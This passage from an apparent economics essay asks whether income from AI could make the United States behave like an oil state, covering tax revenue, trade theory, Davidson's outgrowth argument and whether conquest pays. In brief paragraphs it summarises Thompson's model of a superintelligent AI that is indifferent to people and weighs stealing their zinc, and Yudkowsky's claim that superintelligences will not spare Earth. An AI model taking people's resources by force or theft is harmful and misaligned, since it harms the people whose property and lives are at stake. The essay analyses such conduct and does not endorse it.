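Wealth could make intervention more common in either case. Markowitz (2013) argues in *Going the Distance* that states use their forces more often and farther from home as they get richer or as doing so gets cheaper, and finds support for this in disputes between 1870 and 2000. AI would change both conditions if it made a hegemon richer and replaced some of its soldiers with robots.

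The United States is already a hard case for the distinction between land and markets. Most of its income comes from production and services, and it did not join the Arctic buildup after 2007. Yet the Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists Donald Trump's often-stated desire to take control of Greenland among the new sources of uncertainty in the region. Trump has usually given national security as his reason. One exception does not refute a theory about average tendencies, but Greenland shows that a leader may want land even when his country's economy gives him little reason to.

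### From petrostates to a hegemon

Oil states can show what happens when leaders have money that their citizens did not provide. The evidence suggests that this income makes some already aggressive leaders much more aggressive, but does not by itself make leaders start more disputes. Oil also doesn't seem to bring aggressive leaders to power, since petrostates have had revolutionary governments about as often as other states. An AI-rich United States would therefore have little in common with Qaddafi's Libya unless its politics also changed greatly.

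None of the 31 petrostates in Colgan's study was a global hegemon, and studies disagree about whether major powers start more disputes. Colgan found that they were no more likely to do so than other states, after controlling for traits such as population and income. In one of de Soysa and colleagues' models, a major power was about two and a half times as likely as another state to start a dispute with any given country. De Soysa and colleagues looked at pairs of states and controlled for distance, which may matter because a major power can quarrel with countries that most states cannot reach.

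Oil states also face restraints that a hegemon might not. They need customers, and they have to consider what stronger countries will do. After Saddam Hussein took Kuwait, a coalition led by the United States drove his army out within seven months. If a hegemon seized a neighbor, no stronger state could force it to leave.

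## Would income from AI work like income from oil?

Oil let Saddam Hussein and Sultan Said act as they chose because the money went straight to their governments. Whether AI would do the same for an American president depends on who pays for it, who owns it and how much of the income the government can collect. Drago and Laine think AGI will resemble oil more than the plow or the steam engine, because it takes immense capital to develop and only a few companies and states will control it. They expect its effects to be worse than oil's, and some of the differences between oil and AI support that view. But in late 2026 the United States is very far from depending on AI for its income.

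### Who pays

Beblawi's definition of a rentier state requires the rent to come from abroad, as nearly all of it does in the Gulf. AI companies earn money from both domestic and foreign customers. Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese newswire item on the company's prospectus.

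The other two-thirds is closer to the rent a landlord collects from tenants in his own country. An American law firm that pays for Claude must first earn the money from its clients, who must earn it too. As long as people do most of this earning, a government that taxes AI companies still depends on a productive population, though less directly. This weakens the indirect route, in which AI income frees leaders from their own citizens.

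Drago and Laine think this dependence could end. Companies that own land, power plants, data centers and robots might trade mostly with one another, as when a mine sells copper to a robot factory and buys its robots. The government could tax these sales even if most of the public had no money to spend. Its income would then depend on neither citizens nor foreigners, which has not been true of any oil state. But this requires machines to do nearly all the work, and the businesses that buy AI in 2026 still sell most of what they make to people.

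Foreign sales also matter less to the US government than to an oil state's government. If foreigners still accounted for a third of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, they paid nearly $6 billion of the $17 billion it took in. Losing that revenue would hurt Anthropic badly, but the Treasury would lose only the tax on any profit from it. An oil state that lost its foreign customers would lose most of its budget. The US government can therefore cut off foreign users, as it briefly did in June 2026, at little cost to its own finances, and this strengthens the direct route.

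### Who owns the source

Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hold back democracy only around 1980, after governments had taken control of the money. American AI looks more like the oil industry before then, because private companies own the leading models. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal puts US government spending on non-defense AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

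The government has little formal control over Anthropic, for example. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing made before selling shares to the public, the founders' company gets 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. An independent trust can choose most of the board, and none of the five classes of stock is set aside for the government.

Private ownership leaves the government with only part of the profits. The US federal corporate tax rate is 21 percent, while Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent and owns stakes in many of the fields. The companies can also bargain over what they pay, as Moore's London merchants did. A government that lived off taxes on five AI companies would have to keep them reasonably content. This would be a kind of accountability, but it would benefit founders and shareholders, and the public might get nothing from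 it.

The state could still take control of this wealth, as Beblawi would have expected, without buying the companies. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, even though the military was using Claude in its operations in Iran. Segal considers the designation an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other companies. A government that can threaten AI companies in this way might get much of what it wants from them without owning any shares.

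Other nations can't assume that private owners would treat them better than a government would. Segal warns that the companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules. On the whole, though, private ownership makes AI less like oil and so weakens the argument, at least as long as the owners can say no to the president.

Foreigners own part of the industry too. The Japanese investor SoftBank held about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026. Norway's oil fund owns a little over 1 percent of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Some of the profits from American AI will therefore go abroad, including to Norway's government, which already gets part of its income from oil.

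### Who keeps the gain

The owner of an oil field keeps most of what the oil is worth, but a company that sells AI may keep much less. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, with nearly all the rest going to consumers through lower prices.

Davidson argues in an article for Forethought that much of the gain from AI could end up outside the United States. He says AI creates value only in combination with other things, such as factories, physical labor, expert know-how, supplier relationships and trusted brands. The owners of these things will take part of the gain, and they will take more if several AI companies sell similar products and undercut one another. He adds that most of these factories, workers and brands are in other countries, so most of the value that AI adds should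 arise there.

The United States would look like an oil state only if its AI companies kept a large share of the gains from AI. Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to the world's income, and three-quarters of the resources used with AI are abroad. If American AI companies keep a tenth of the gain, they get $1 trillion, other Americans get $2.25 trillion and foreigners get $6.75 trillion. If the companies keep 60 percent, they get $6 trillion and foreigners get $3 trillion.

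Davidson presents this as a hope, not a forecast. His two reasons hold only while the factories and know-how remain scarce. A German toolmaker's experience would be worth much less if AI could design a good machine without it and have robots build the machine in Texas. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to first charge everyone else for using their models, then expand into other industries in this way. An AI company that developed its own medicines would keep the profit that a Swiss drugmaker might otherwise earn.

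So foreigners are likely to get a large share of the gains as long as AI needs what they own. The advances that would make AI income big enough to live on would also reduce that share.

### Copying and running out

A rival can train an AI model that does much the same work as an existing one, whereas nobody can copy an oil field. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is small beside $17 billion of sales, but an oil exporter with no close competitors would not have had to offer those cuts and discounts.

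Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic lowers the profits that the United States can tax, but doesn't give other countries a supplier outside American control. A Chinese competitor lowers those profits and also gives other countries such a supplier. Segal counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. In May 2025 the United States also had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, while China had 15 percent. Competition among American companies could therefore leave the US government with little AI rent but a great deal of power over countries that rely on American models.

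AI that improves itself could make copying much harder. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Segal thinks self-improving AI, together with the huge cost of energy and computing, could put the leaders permanently out of reach of middle powers. Such a lead would be as hard to copy as an oil field.

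Drago and Laine put more weight on the fact that oil, unlike AI, runs out. Saudi Arabia plans, through Vision 2030, to develop other industries before demand for its oil falls, and they note that it has tried to reform its treatment of women over the same period. This difference strengthens the argument, because a government living off AI would have no such reason to prepare for a time when it needs its people's work.

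But AI goes out of date, whereas an oil state can neglect new investment for years and still pump oil from its old wells. OpenAI's revenue growth reportedly stalled within weeks of the release of a poorly received model (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace.

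A hegemon that wants to stay ahead therefore has to keep attracting investors and researchers and securing foreign chips. Many of the researchers come from abroad. According to Segal, China trains close to half of the world's best AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. For now, this dependence weakens the argument that AI income would work like oil income, though AI that could do the research itself would remove much of the need for human researchers.

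### How many people it takes

Beblawi's Arab oil states needed very few workers to produce their oil, and frontier AI needs similarly few for the revenue it earns. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would take in about $6.2 million per employee in a full year, close to the roughly $6 million at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

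The comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should, because people outside the company do much of the work. Anthropic spent 48 percent of its second-quarter revenue on computing, which paid for chips, buildings and electricity that others produced. Oil companies also rely on contractors, though, and neither industry comes close to employing a country's whole workforce.

AI income most resembles oil income in how few workers it needs, and this resemblance supports the argument. Ordinary citizens don't work in the AI industry, so they can't stop its income by refusing to work. The few people who do work in it have a lot of leverage for now, much as a small group of oil workers could shut down an oil state's exports. Even they would lose that leverage if AI took over their jobs, as Drago and Laine expect it to take over those of soldiers and officials.

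### Is there any rent yet?

OpenAI earns no rent, because it doesn't yet cover its costs. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, or $12.5 billion a quarter. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest reported quarter was $13.5 billion.

Anthropic's case is less clear. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net losses are far larger, but they come mostly from accounting charges. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, attributes $34 billion of the company's $42 billion loss in 2025 to one such charge.

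Investors had put about $141 billion into Anthropic by June, and it still had $132 billion of cash and short-term investments. At an ordinary return of 8 percent a year, it would owe investors less than $200 million a quarter on the roughly $9 billion difference. By this rough estimate, Anthropic earned perhaps $800 million in rent in the second quarter, about as much as the federal government collects every two hours.

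Suppliers have done much better. Nvidia reported a net profit of about $32 billion on $57 billion of revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2025. A company keeps 56 cents of every dollar of revenue only if its customers have few alternatives, so a good part of this profit is probably rent, though some of it is a reward for years of research. The cloud companies are also well placed. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, and Rijo notes that Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic and resell its models. If AI produces large rents, many of them may show up in these older companies' profits.

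Investors expect future rents. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, Landymore reports, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That price makes little sense unless investors expect profits far above an ordinary return. They may be wrong, especially if competition keeps pushing prices down.

### AI and the federal budget

At their recent pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in just under $10 billion a month. The federal government took in $369 billion in October 2026, according to Reuters' *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (2026). If the government had seized all of both companies' revenue that month, the money would have equaled less than 3 percent of its receipts.

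It would have made little difference to the deficit either. Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) puts the deficit at about 17 times the two companies' combined annual revenue. The United States also owes more than $40 trillion, so it still needs lenders, many of them foreign. Rulers with savings from oil have depended much less on lenders.

Drago and Laine use the shares of state revenue that Norway and Saudi Arabia get from oil as benchmarks for the intelligence curse. The table shows how much revenue the United States would need from AI to reach those shares if its total receipts stayed where they were in October.

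| | Norway's level (30 percent) | Saudi Arabia's level (75 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Government income from AI, per month | $111 billion | $277 billion |
| AI profits needed at the 21 percent US corporate tax rate | $527 billion | $1,318 billion |
| AI profits needed at Norway's 78 percent oil tax rate | $142 billion | $355 billion |

To match Norway under current tax law, monthly profits from AI would have to be about 54 times the current combined monthly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. With Norway's tax rate, they would still have to be 14 times that revenue. Changing the tax law could therefore do as much as several years of growth to create an AI rentier state.

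These two companies are only part of the industry. Nvidia alone takes in more than both of them, and Google and Microsoft earn a lot from AI that is hard to separate from their other income. Growth could also close the gap quickly, though only if nearly all the revenue were profit. If the two companies' revenue doubled every year, it would be 54 times as large in a little under six years. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, but its quarterly growth then slowed from 144 to 47 percent. OpenAI's revenue was flat from September to November.

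A weakness of the benchmark is that Norway has one of the most accountable governments in the world, so a country could reach Norway's level without any sign of the intelligence curse. It would be more worrying if AI supplied a large share of revenue and a president could spend that money without Congress's approval.

### Stakes, levies and public funds

The US government has begun to collect some money from the industry outside ordinary taxes. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised the company in grants. Intel had stopped paying dividends by then, so the stake brought in no regular income. The government would profit only by selling the shares after they rose in value.

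Levies on chip exports look more like oil royalties. The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December 2025 Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip if the government got 25 percent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which made collecting that share legally awkward. In January 2026 his administration put a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips entering the United States, which covers chips made in Taiwan that pass through on their way to China.

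If Chinese customers bought $20 billion of these chips a year, a levy of a quarter would raise only $5 billion, less than half a day of federal receipts. But the levy would still bring in foreign money for a scarce product and give the government a financial reason to keep selling to a rival. In this respect, becoming more like an oil state would make the United States slightly more dependent on foreigners.

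A public fund could collect far more. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would give $37.5 billion of shares in the first year, far more than it could pay out of its current profits. Altman wanted the fund to distribute its money to all adult citizens. If the payments were automatic, a president would have no extra money to spend. A fund whose managers answered to the president would be much more like the oil money that Saddam Hussein controlled.

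### If wages shrink

AI could also change where governments get their revenue, even without a new tax or fund. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from people's work. If AI takes over that work, the share of revenue that comes from it will fall.

Suppose an economy pays 60 in wages, taxed at 30 percent, and 40 to the owners of companies and land, taxed at 20 percent. AI then cuts wages to 20 and raises owners' income to 100.

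| | Wages | Owners' income | Tax on wages | Tax on owners | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| After AI | 20 | 100 | 6 | 20 | 26 |

The government collects the same amount as before, even though workers have lost two-thirds of their pay. A 10 percent rise in wages would once have added 1.8 to its revenue and would now add only 0.6. The government therefore has much less financial reason to care whether wages rise, which is the change Drago and Laine fear.

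Income from AI would not automatically make a country a rentier state. If most citizens owned shares, for example through their pensions, they would still be paying for the government and could object to how it spent the money. If a few thousand people owned nearly all the shares, the government would depend on them instead. So how widely people own AI and the companies that use it may matter as much as how much income AI produces.

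In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider two stages of this shift. In the first, AI displaces human labor, and consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue. The government would then earn more when its citizens spend more, which seems to give it a reason to want them to prosper, but that reason is weaker for people who live on government payments, as many may. If the government pays someone $20,000 a year and gets $4,000 back in consumption taxes, it is still $16,000 worse off, and that person can't pressure it by refusing to spend.

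In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources, for instance by buying chips and electricity to expand. Human consumption becomes too small a share of the economy for taxes on it to raise enough revenue, so the government has to tax the AI systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, where a fishing fleet that takes too much this year leaves fewer fish to breed. Taxing AI too heavily slows its growth and leaves less to tax later, so the best rate depends on how much people value the future.

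A government at this stage would earn its income much as the rulers Beblawi described did, from a source that needs very few people. Unlike theirs, its source could keep growing and would not need foreign customers. This kind of AI income fits both routes better than oil does, but it comes from a theoretical model, and the federal budget of 2026 is still funded mainly by people with jobs.

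## Would an AI-rich state still gain from trading with others?

A government that lived off AI might still want copper from Chile or chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. The January 2026 forum post on AGI and the international order argued that a far more productive nation would find little worth trading for. But according to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, published in 1817, a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at making everything. The theory doesn't establish how large the gain is, or whether the stronger country would do better by taking what its partner has.

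### Comparative advantage

Suppose a home country has 1,000 hours of work, and each hour produces either 100 units of software or 10 units of minerals. Its partner has 500 hours, and each hour produces one unit of either. The partner's miners are a tenth as productive as the home country's. But the home country gives up 10 units of software for each unit of minerals it produces, while the partner gives up only one. Because the partner gives up less software, economists say it has a comparative advantage in minerals.

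Both countries gain if they trade at any price between 1 and 10 units of software per unit of minerals. At a price of 5, home buys the partner's 500 units of minerals for 2,500 units of software, which take 25 hours to write. Home would have needed 50 hours to dig the minerals itself. The partner gets five times as much software as it could have written in the 500 hours it spent mining.

If AI makes home ten times as productive in both goods, home still gives up 10 units of software for each unit of minerals it produces, so the same trade still benefits both sides.

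### How much would home lose without trade?

Even if the partner gave its minerals away, home would save only the 50 hours it would have spent digging them. In that time it could make 5,000 units of software, or 5 percent of the 100,000 units it could produce in total. Home can gain no more than this from the trade, which also limits its economic need for the partner. The table shows how AI could change this limit.

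| What AI makes ten times as productive | Minerals the partner can supply | Hours home would need to dig them | Upper limit on home's gain, as a share of its income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 50 | 5% |
| Both goods at home | 500 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Only software at home | 500 | 50 | 5% |
| Both goods in both countries | 5,000 | 50 | 5% |

Home always gains something from trade, but it needs its partner less when AI improves all production at home and none abroad. If AI progress is uneven, the goods whose production it doesn't improve become bottlenecks. In the third row, home must give up 100 units of software for each unit of minerals it digs, so the partner's 500 units of minerals are worth ten times as much software as before. AI has so far improved software much more than mining, which puts the United States closer to the third row than the second.

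In the second row, the minerals are still worth 5,000 units of software. They matter less only because home can now produce a million units. In the earlier model of a hegemon's effort, home would therefore treat the partner as well as before, unless being rich made it value those 5,000 units less.

The upper limit also assumes that the home country can mine its own minerals. If it had no ore, or didn't know how to build a machine it bought abroad, losing the partner could cost far more than the import bill suggests.

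The partner is in a much weaker position than home. If trade at a price of 5 stopped, the partner's income measured in software would fall by 80 percent, while home would lose 2.5 percent, or 0.25 percent after AI had improved both goods. Home could threaten to stop trading unless the partner accepted a price close to 1. Textbook models of trade usually leave out such threats. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue that in economic models that include conflict, comparative advantage can be distorted and power can determine prices.

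### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The second row of the table applies only if home improves at everything while its partner does not improve. Davidson examines how a lead in AI might produce something like this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a Forethought article he describes as speculative.

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, with output doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion. Davidson expects AGI to change this because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. In his simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size:

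*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace of growth. Two economies of 60 and 40 that at first grow at 6 and 4 percent a year reach 150 and 67 after ten years, and 1,500 and 111 after 16. By then the larger one's share of their combined output has risen from 60 to 93 percent. No real economy could follow this curve for long, since the formula soon gives infinite output, but a leader might pull far ahead before it hit physical limits.

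Davidson considers four objections. The first is that countries trade, so a group of trading partners can grow as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries that produce the rest traded freely with one another, they would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

He thinks the United States could reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (A 25 percent share can't rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a 73 percent share.) But Britain is an awkward precedent for self-sufficiency, because its cotton mills relied entirely on imported cotton, so it needed more from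 abroad as its share grew.

The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Chips require machines and materials from many countries, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could replace ASML's machines. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third. But if every country suffered equally, the United States would keep its share of world output and could then outgrow the others. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten a break to get a trade deal that preserved its lead. If output were doubling every year, a few bad months might seem acceptable.

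Davidson finds the third objection, that other countries can copy the leader, the most convincing. Japan and China grew quickly in the 20th century by adopting technology that others had invented. Chinese developers built DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, partly by copying American training techniques. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works. To prevent such copying, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad, and the companies would resist.

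Copying would be even harder to prevent if AI did much of its work in foreign factories. Davidson imagines an American AI system telling German workers how to build robots in a German factory, where those robots would then build the next generation. As long as AI works this way, the gains from trade are very large and the leader has good reason to keep trading.

However, copying might become too slow to help. If AI sped up invention a hundredfold while foreign engineers still took months to understand a new product, it would be obsolete by the time they could make it. Other countries could keep up only if they had AI nearly as good as the leader's, which they might buy from American companies or from China.

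The fourth objection is that outgrowing the world would set a bad precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can form a group and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, so each member has to worry about being left behind next. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold such a group together, and that a single country has a government to stop it from splitting.

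He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks an American-led bloc might do this to authoritarian countries by extending today's controls on chip exports. A small group might also do it after seizing power in Washington. Such a lead could become permanent if the country then claimed most of the energy and materials in space.

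A government would take this path only if it preferred a larger share of world output to a larger income, at least for a while. If it only wanted its country to be rich, it would let its companies sell to Germany. Even a country that produced 99 percent of the world's output might depend on something in the other 1 percent, as the chip industry depends on ASML.

Replacing everything that other countries supply would take time even with very good AI. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of factories, machines and other productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion would have to double it nine times to overtake the rest of the world. Davidson originally expected one doubling to take about a year just after AGI, though he now thinks it could be faster. The United States would start with far more than $1 trillion and need fewer doublings, but at one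 doubling a year it could still want foreign factories for several years.

### Countries that sell labor

Bangladesh and many other countries earn most of their export income from clothes and other simple goods that take a lot of labor to make. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) show how AI could leave such countries poorer even as the world gets richer.

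In their model, the world produces goods from capital, *K*, which includes machines and people's skills, and ordinary labor, *L*. Output is *K*^*α* *L*^(1−*α*), and workers earn the share 1 − *α* of it. An innovation that moves tasks from people to machines raises *α*. World output then grows, which helps workers, but their share of it shrinks. They lose overall if

*K*/*L* < *e*^(1/(1−*α*))

Suppose the world has 300 units of capital and 100 of labor, and AI raises *α* from 0.4 to 0.5. Output rises from 155 to 173, but workers' total income falls from 93 to 87. A country that sells only labor loses 7 percent of its income while the world gets 12 percent richer. With 1,000 units of capital, the same increase in *α* would raise workers' income by 5 percent, because labor is so scarce relative to capital that saving some of it increases output enough to make up for workers' smaller share.

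Countries that sell oil or other natural resources face a similar risk if AI helps their customers use less of them. But AI that replaces workers tends to help these countries, at least at first, because the world produces more and so needs more materials.

Workers may do better in the long run, because AI makes capital more productive, which encourages investment and raises wages. Under standard assumptions, workers end up better off if production requires only capital and labor. If it also requires land or minerals in fixed supply, their owners can capture the gains and leave workers worse off. In the extreme case where machines can replace workers completely, Korinek and Stiglitz find that all the long-run gains from higher productivity go to the owners of natural resources.

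No institution can tax the countries that gain and compensate those that lose on a large scale, so the exporting country can lose heavily even if no one meant to harm it.

It also loses leverage. In the example, losing 1 percent of the world's labor would at first reduce world output by about 0.6 percent, and after the innovation by only 0.5 percent. The loss of leverage is small because the formula assumes labor is always necessary, so output is zero if *L* is zero. AGI could make labor unnecessary, so the model probably understates how much bargaining power these countries would lose. Countries such as Chile that sell scarce minerals would keep more of their bargaining power, but other states would also have more to gain by seizing their resources.

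### When does taking beat trading?

Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage shows that trading is better than having no dealings at all, but not that it is better than conquest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, makes this point about superintelligent AI and humans in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He argues that the theory didn't guarantee that Europeans arriving in the Americas would gain more by trading with the people there than by taking their land. The theory also assumes that everyone's labor continues to exist. For example, horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay.

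In the software and minerals example, suppose home's machines could dig 5,000 units a year from the mine where the partner's workers dig 500. Home would then gain much more from controlling the mine than from buying its output. It could offer to lease the mine for more than the partner earns from it, and both countries would benefit. Whether home leased the mine or seized it by force would depend on which cost less.

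One reason to expect more conquest after AGI is that property is easier to steal than people's work. Today, people's work produces most of a rich country's income. A conqueror can't easily force engineers to be inventive, and many of them will leave, so an invasion destroys much of what it was meant to capture. AGI would push the value of human work down toward the cost of having a machine do it. Most income would then come from land, minerals, power plants and machines, which a conqueror could seize and use with its own AI, without the local people's cooperation.

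Suppose a country produces 100 a year, with 70 coming from people's work and 30 from property. A conqueror can keep all the income from property but only 10 of the 70. It spends 50 a year on the occupation and gives up 5 it used to gain from trade, so it loses 15 a year. Now suppose AI has reduced the income from work to 10 and raised the income from property to 90. With the same costs, the conqueror gains 35 a year even if it gets nothing from people's work.

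Korinek and Stiglitz's extreme case supports the premise that wealth could move from labor to natural resources. But the example assumes that the cost of occupation stays the same and that the property survives. Defenders can flood a mine or wipe a data center. And while AI still needs German workers and their know-how, as Davidson expects it to at first, invading Germany would ruin what made it worth having. The argument therefore applies to a later period, when machines can do nearly everything.

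Weaker countries might also be able to make theft unprofitable. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a powerful AI that cares nothing for people but wants zinc that they own. If people can punish theft, and are better off punishing it than putting up with it, the AI does better by paying for the zinc. If they can't punish it, they can still refuse to produce more than they need to live on. A patient AI would then pay for goods in advance, because it can't steal what hasn't been made. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome requires an AI that people can neither punish nor escape, and that cares little about the future.

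Refusing to produce works well for a country whose wealth comes from skilled work, but less well for one whose wealth is in the ground. Zinc ore, for example, already exists, so if the stronger side has robots that can mine it, that side loses very little when the owners refuse to dig.

### Does conquest pay?

The Persian Gulf is a good place to test this argument because much of its states' wealth is already in a form that a conqueror could use without most of the population. In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) ask why powerful countries no longer conquer such places. They use the costs of comparable wars to estimate how profitable seizing the Gulf's oil and gas would be for the United States, a highly productive country, and for Iraq, a much less productive one.

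Productivity affects the profits of conquest in two ways. A more productive country needs fewer people and machines to win a war, but each of them could earn more at home. Suppose a conquest worth 100 requires 120 machines that could each earn 1 in civilian work, so the conqueror loses 20. If AI makes machines ten times as productive in both war and civilian work, the conquest takes only 12 machines, but each could earn 10, so the cost is still 120. If productivity rises tenfold in civilian work but only fivefold in war, the conquest takes 24 machines and costs 240. If it rises fivefold in civilian work and tenfold in war, the cost falls to 60 and the conqueror gains 40.

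Coe and Markowitz find that since at least 1950, countries have invested mostly in civilian innovation, so rising productivity should have made conquest less profitable. Their estimates for the Gulf support this, and the effect is large enough that conquest is generally unprofitable for today's highly productive states, even when the prize is oil. This fits Markowitz's theory that states that get their income from producing goods want markets more than land.

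Easily captured wealth is therefore not enough to make conquest profitable, but AI could still change that result. The same AI system might design drugs and plan attacks, which would narrow the gap between civilian and military progress. Robots could make occupation, often the expensive part of a war, much cheaper. If AI made minerals scarce relative to everything else, the captured minerals would be worth more. At a value of 300 instead of 100, the conquest in the example would be profitable in every case.

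A very rich hegemon could also buy minerals cheaply. After AI raises its productivity in both goods tenfold, home can buy the partner's 500 units with the output of two and a half of its 1,000 hours of work. An invasion would have to cost even less than that to be worthwhile, unless the partner refused to sell or demanded a much higher price.

### Trade and the threat of war

Coe and Markowitz compare the profits and costs of a single conquest. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, also consider what a country loses by living beside an armed rival. In their model, two countries dispute a resource such as land or oil over two periods. Each first decides how much of its own holdings to turn into weapons. They then either fight a war in which the winner takes everything, or divide what is left in proportion to their weapons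 and trade.

War can destroy part of the resource and ends trade for good, but it spares the winner from having to arm in the second period. Peace allows trade, but the countries can't make binding promises about how they will divide the resource later, so they may have to arm again.

The gains from trade depend on how easily one country's goods can replace the other's, measured by θ. If the two countries have equal resources, trade multiplies what each can consume by 2^((1−θ)/θ). Trade therefore doubles consumption when θ is 1/2 and adds nothing when θ is 1, because the goods are then interchangeable.

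Larger gains from trade also lead to smaller arsenals. With no gains from trade, two equal countries that settle peacefully still turn half of their total resource into weapons. If trade doubles consumption, they turn either a third of the resource into weapons or none. They can disarm completely because half of the resource with trade is worth as much as all of it without trade, so neither country gains by seizing the other's share.

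The table applies their formulas to a few cases in which both countries value the second period as much as the first. Peace is stable if both countries prefer it to war and neither would gain by attacking.

| Gains from trade between equal countries | Part of the resource that war destroys | When peace is stable |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Never |
| 19% | None | If the smaller country holds less than about 0.04% of the resource |
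| 35% | None | If the smaller country holds less than about 5% |
| 54% or more | None | Always |
| 19% | 10% | If the smaller country holds less than about 7% |
| Any, even none | 40% or more | Always |

Large gains from trade keep the peace no matter how the countries divide the resource, but small gains can do so only if the division is very unequal. Equal rivals spend heavily on weapons, so each could save a lot by winning one war and never having to arm again. A tiny country can't afford many weapons, so its large neighbor doesn't need to spend much on them either. The neighbor would save little by conquering it and would lose the trade.

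This is modestly good news for small countries beside an AI-rich hegemon. If AI made the hegemon's weapons much better, the effect in the model would be roughly the same as shrinking its opponent. Peace would be less burdensome for the hegemon and therefore more stable. But the settlement still depends on the balance of weapons, so the smaller country would keep its independence on worse terms.

The prospect of even modest war damage helps protect the smaller country. With gains from trade of 19 percent, a war that destroys a tenth of the resource raises the smaller country's limit from 0.04 to 7 percent. AI weapons that could capture mines and power plants without damaging them would remove some of this protection.

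The model also assumes that a conqueror can't learn to make what the loser used to make. That is reasonable for Dutch chipmaking machines today, but AGI might change that. If the hegemon's AI could produce everything its neighbor sells, the gains from trade would disappear, as in the first row of the table. If war also destroyed nothing, the stronger country would prefer war when resources are unequal, because it would lose nothing by fighting and would no longer have to pay for an army to watch its neighbor.

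## Have dominant states treated others worse when they needed them less?

Models can show when a hegemon would gain from trading with its neighbors or attacking them, but governments don't always do what would benefit them most. Two historical cases give some idea of what dominant states do in practice. Sixteenth-century Spain had a large income from American silver, and the United States has usually depended less on foreign trade than other rich countries.

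### Spanish silver

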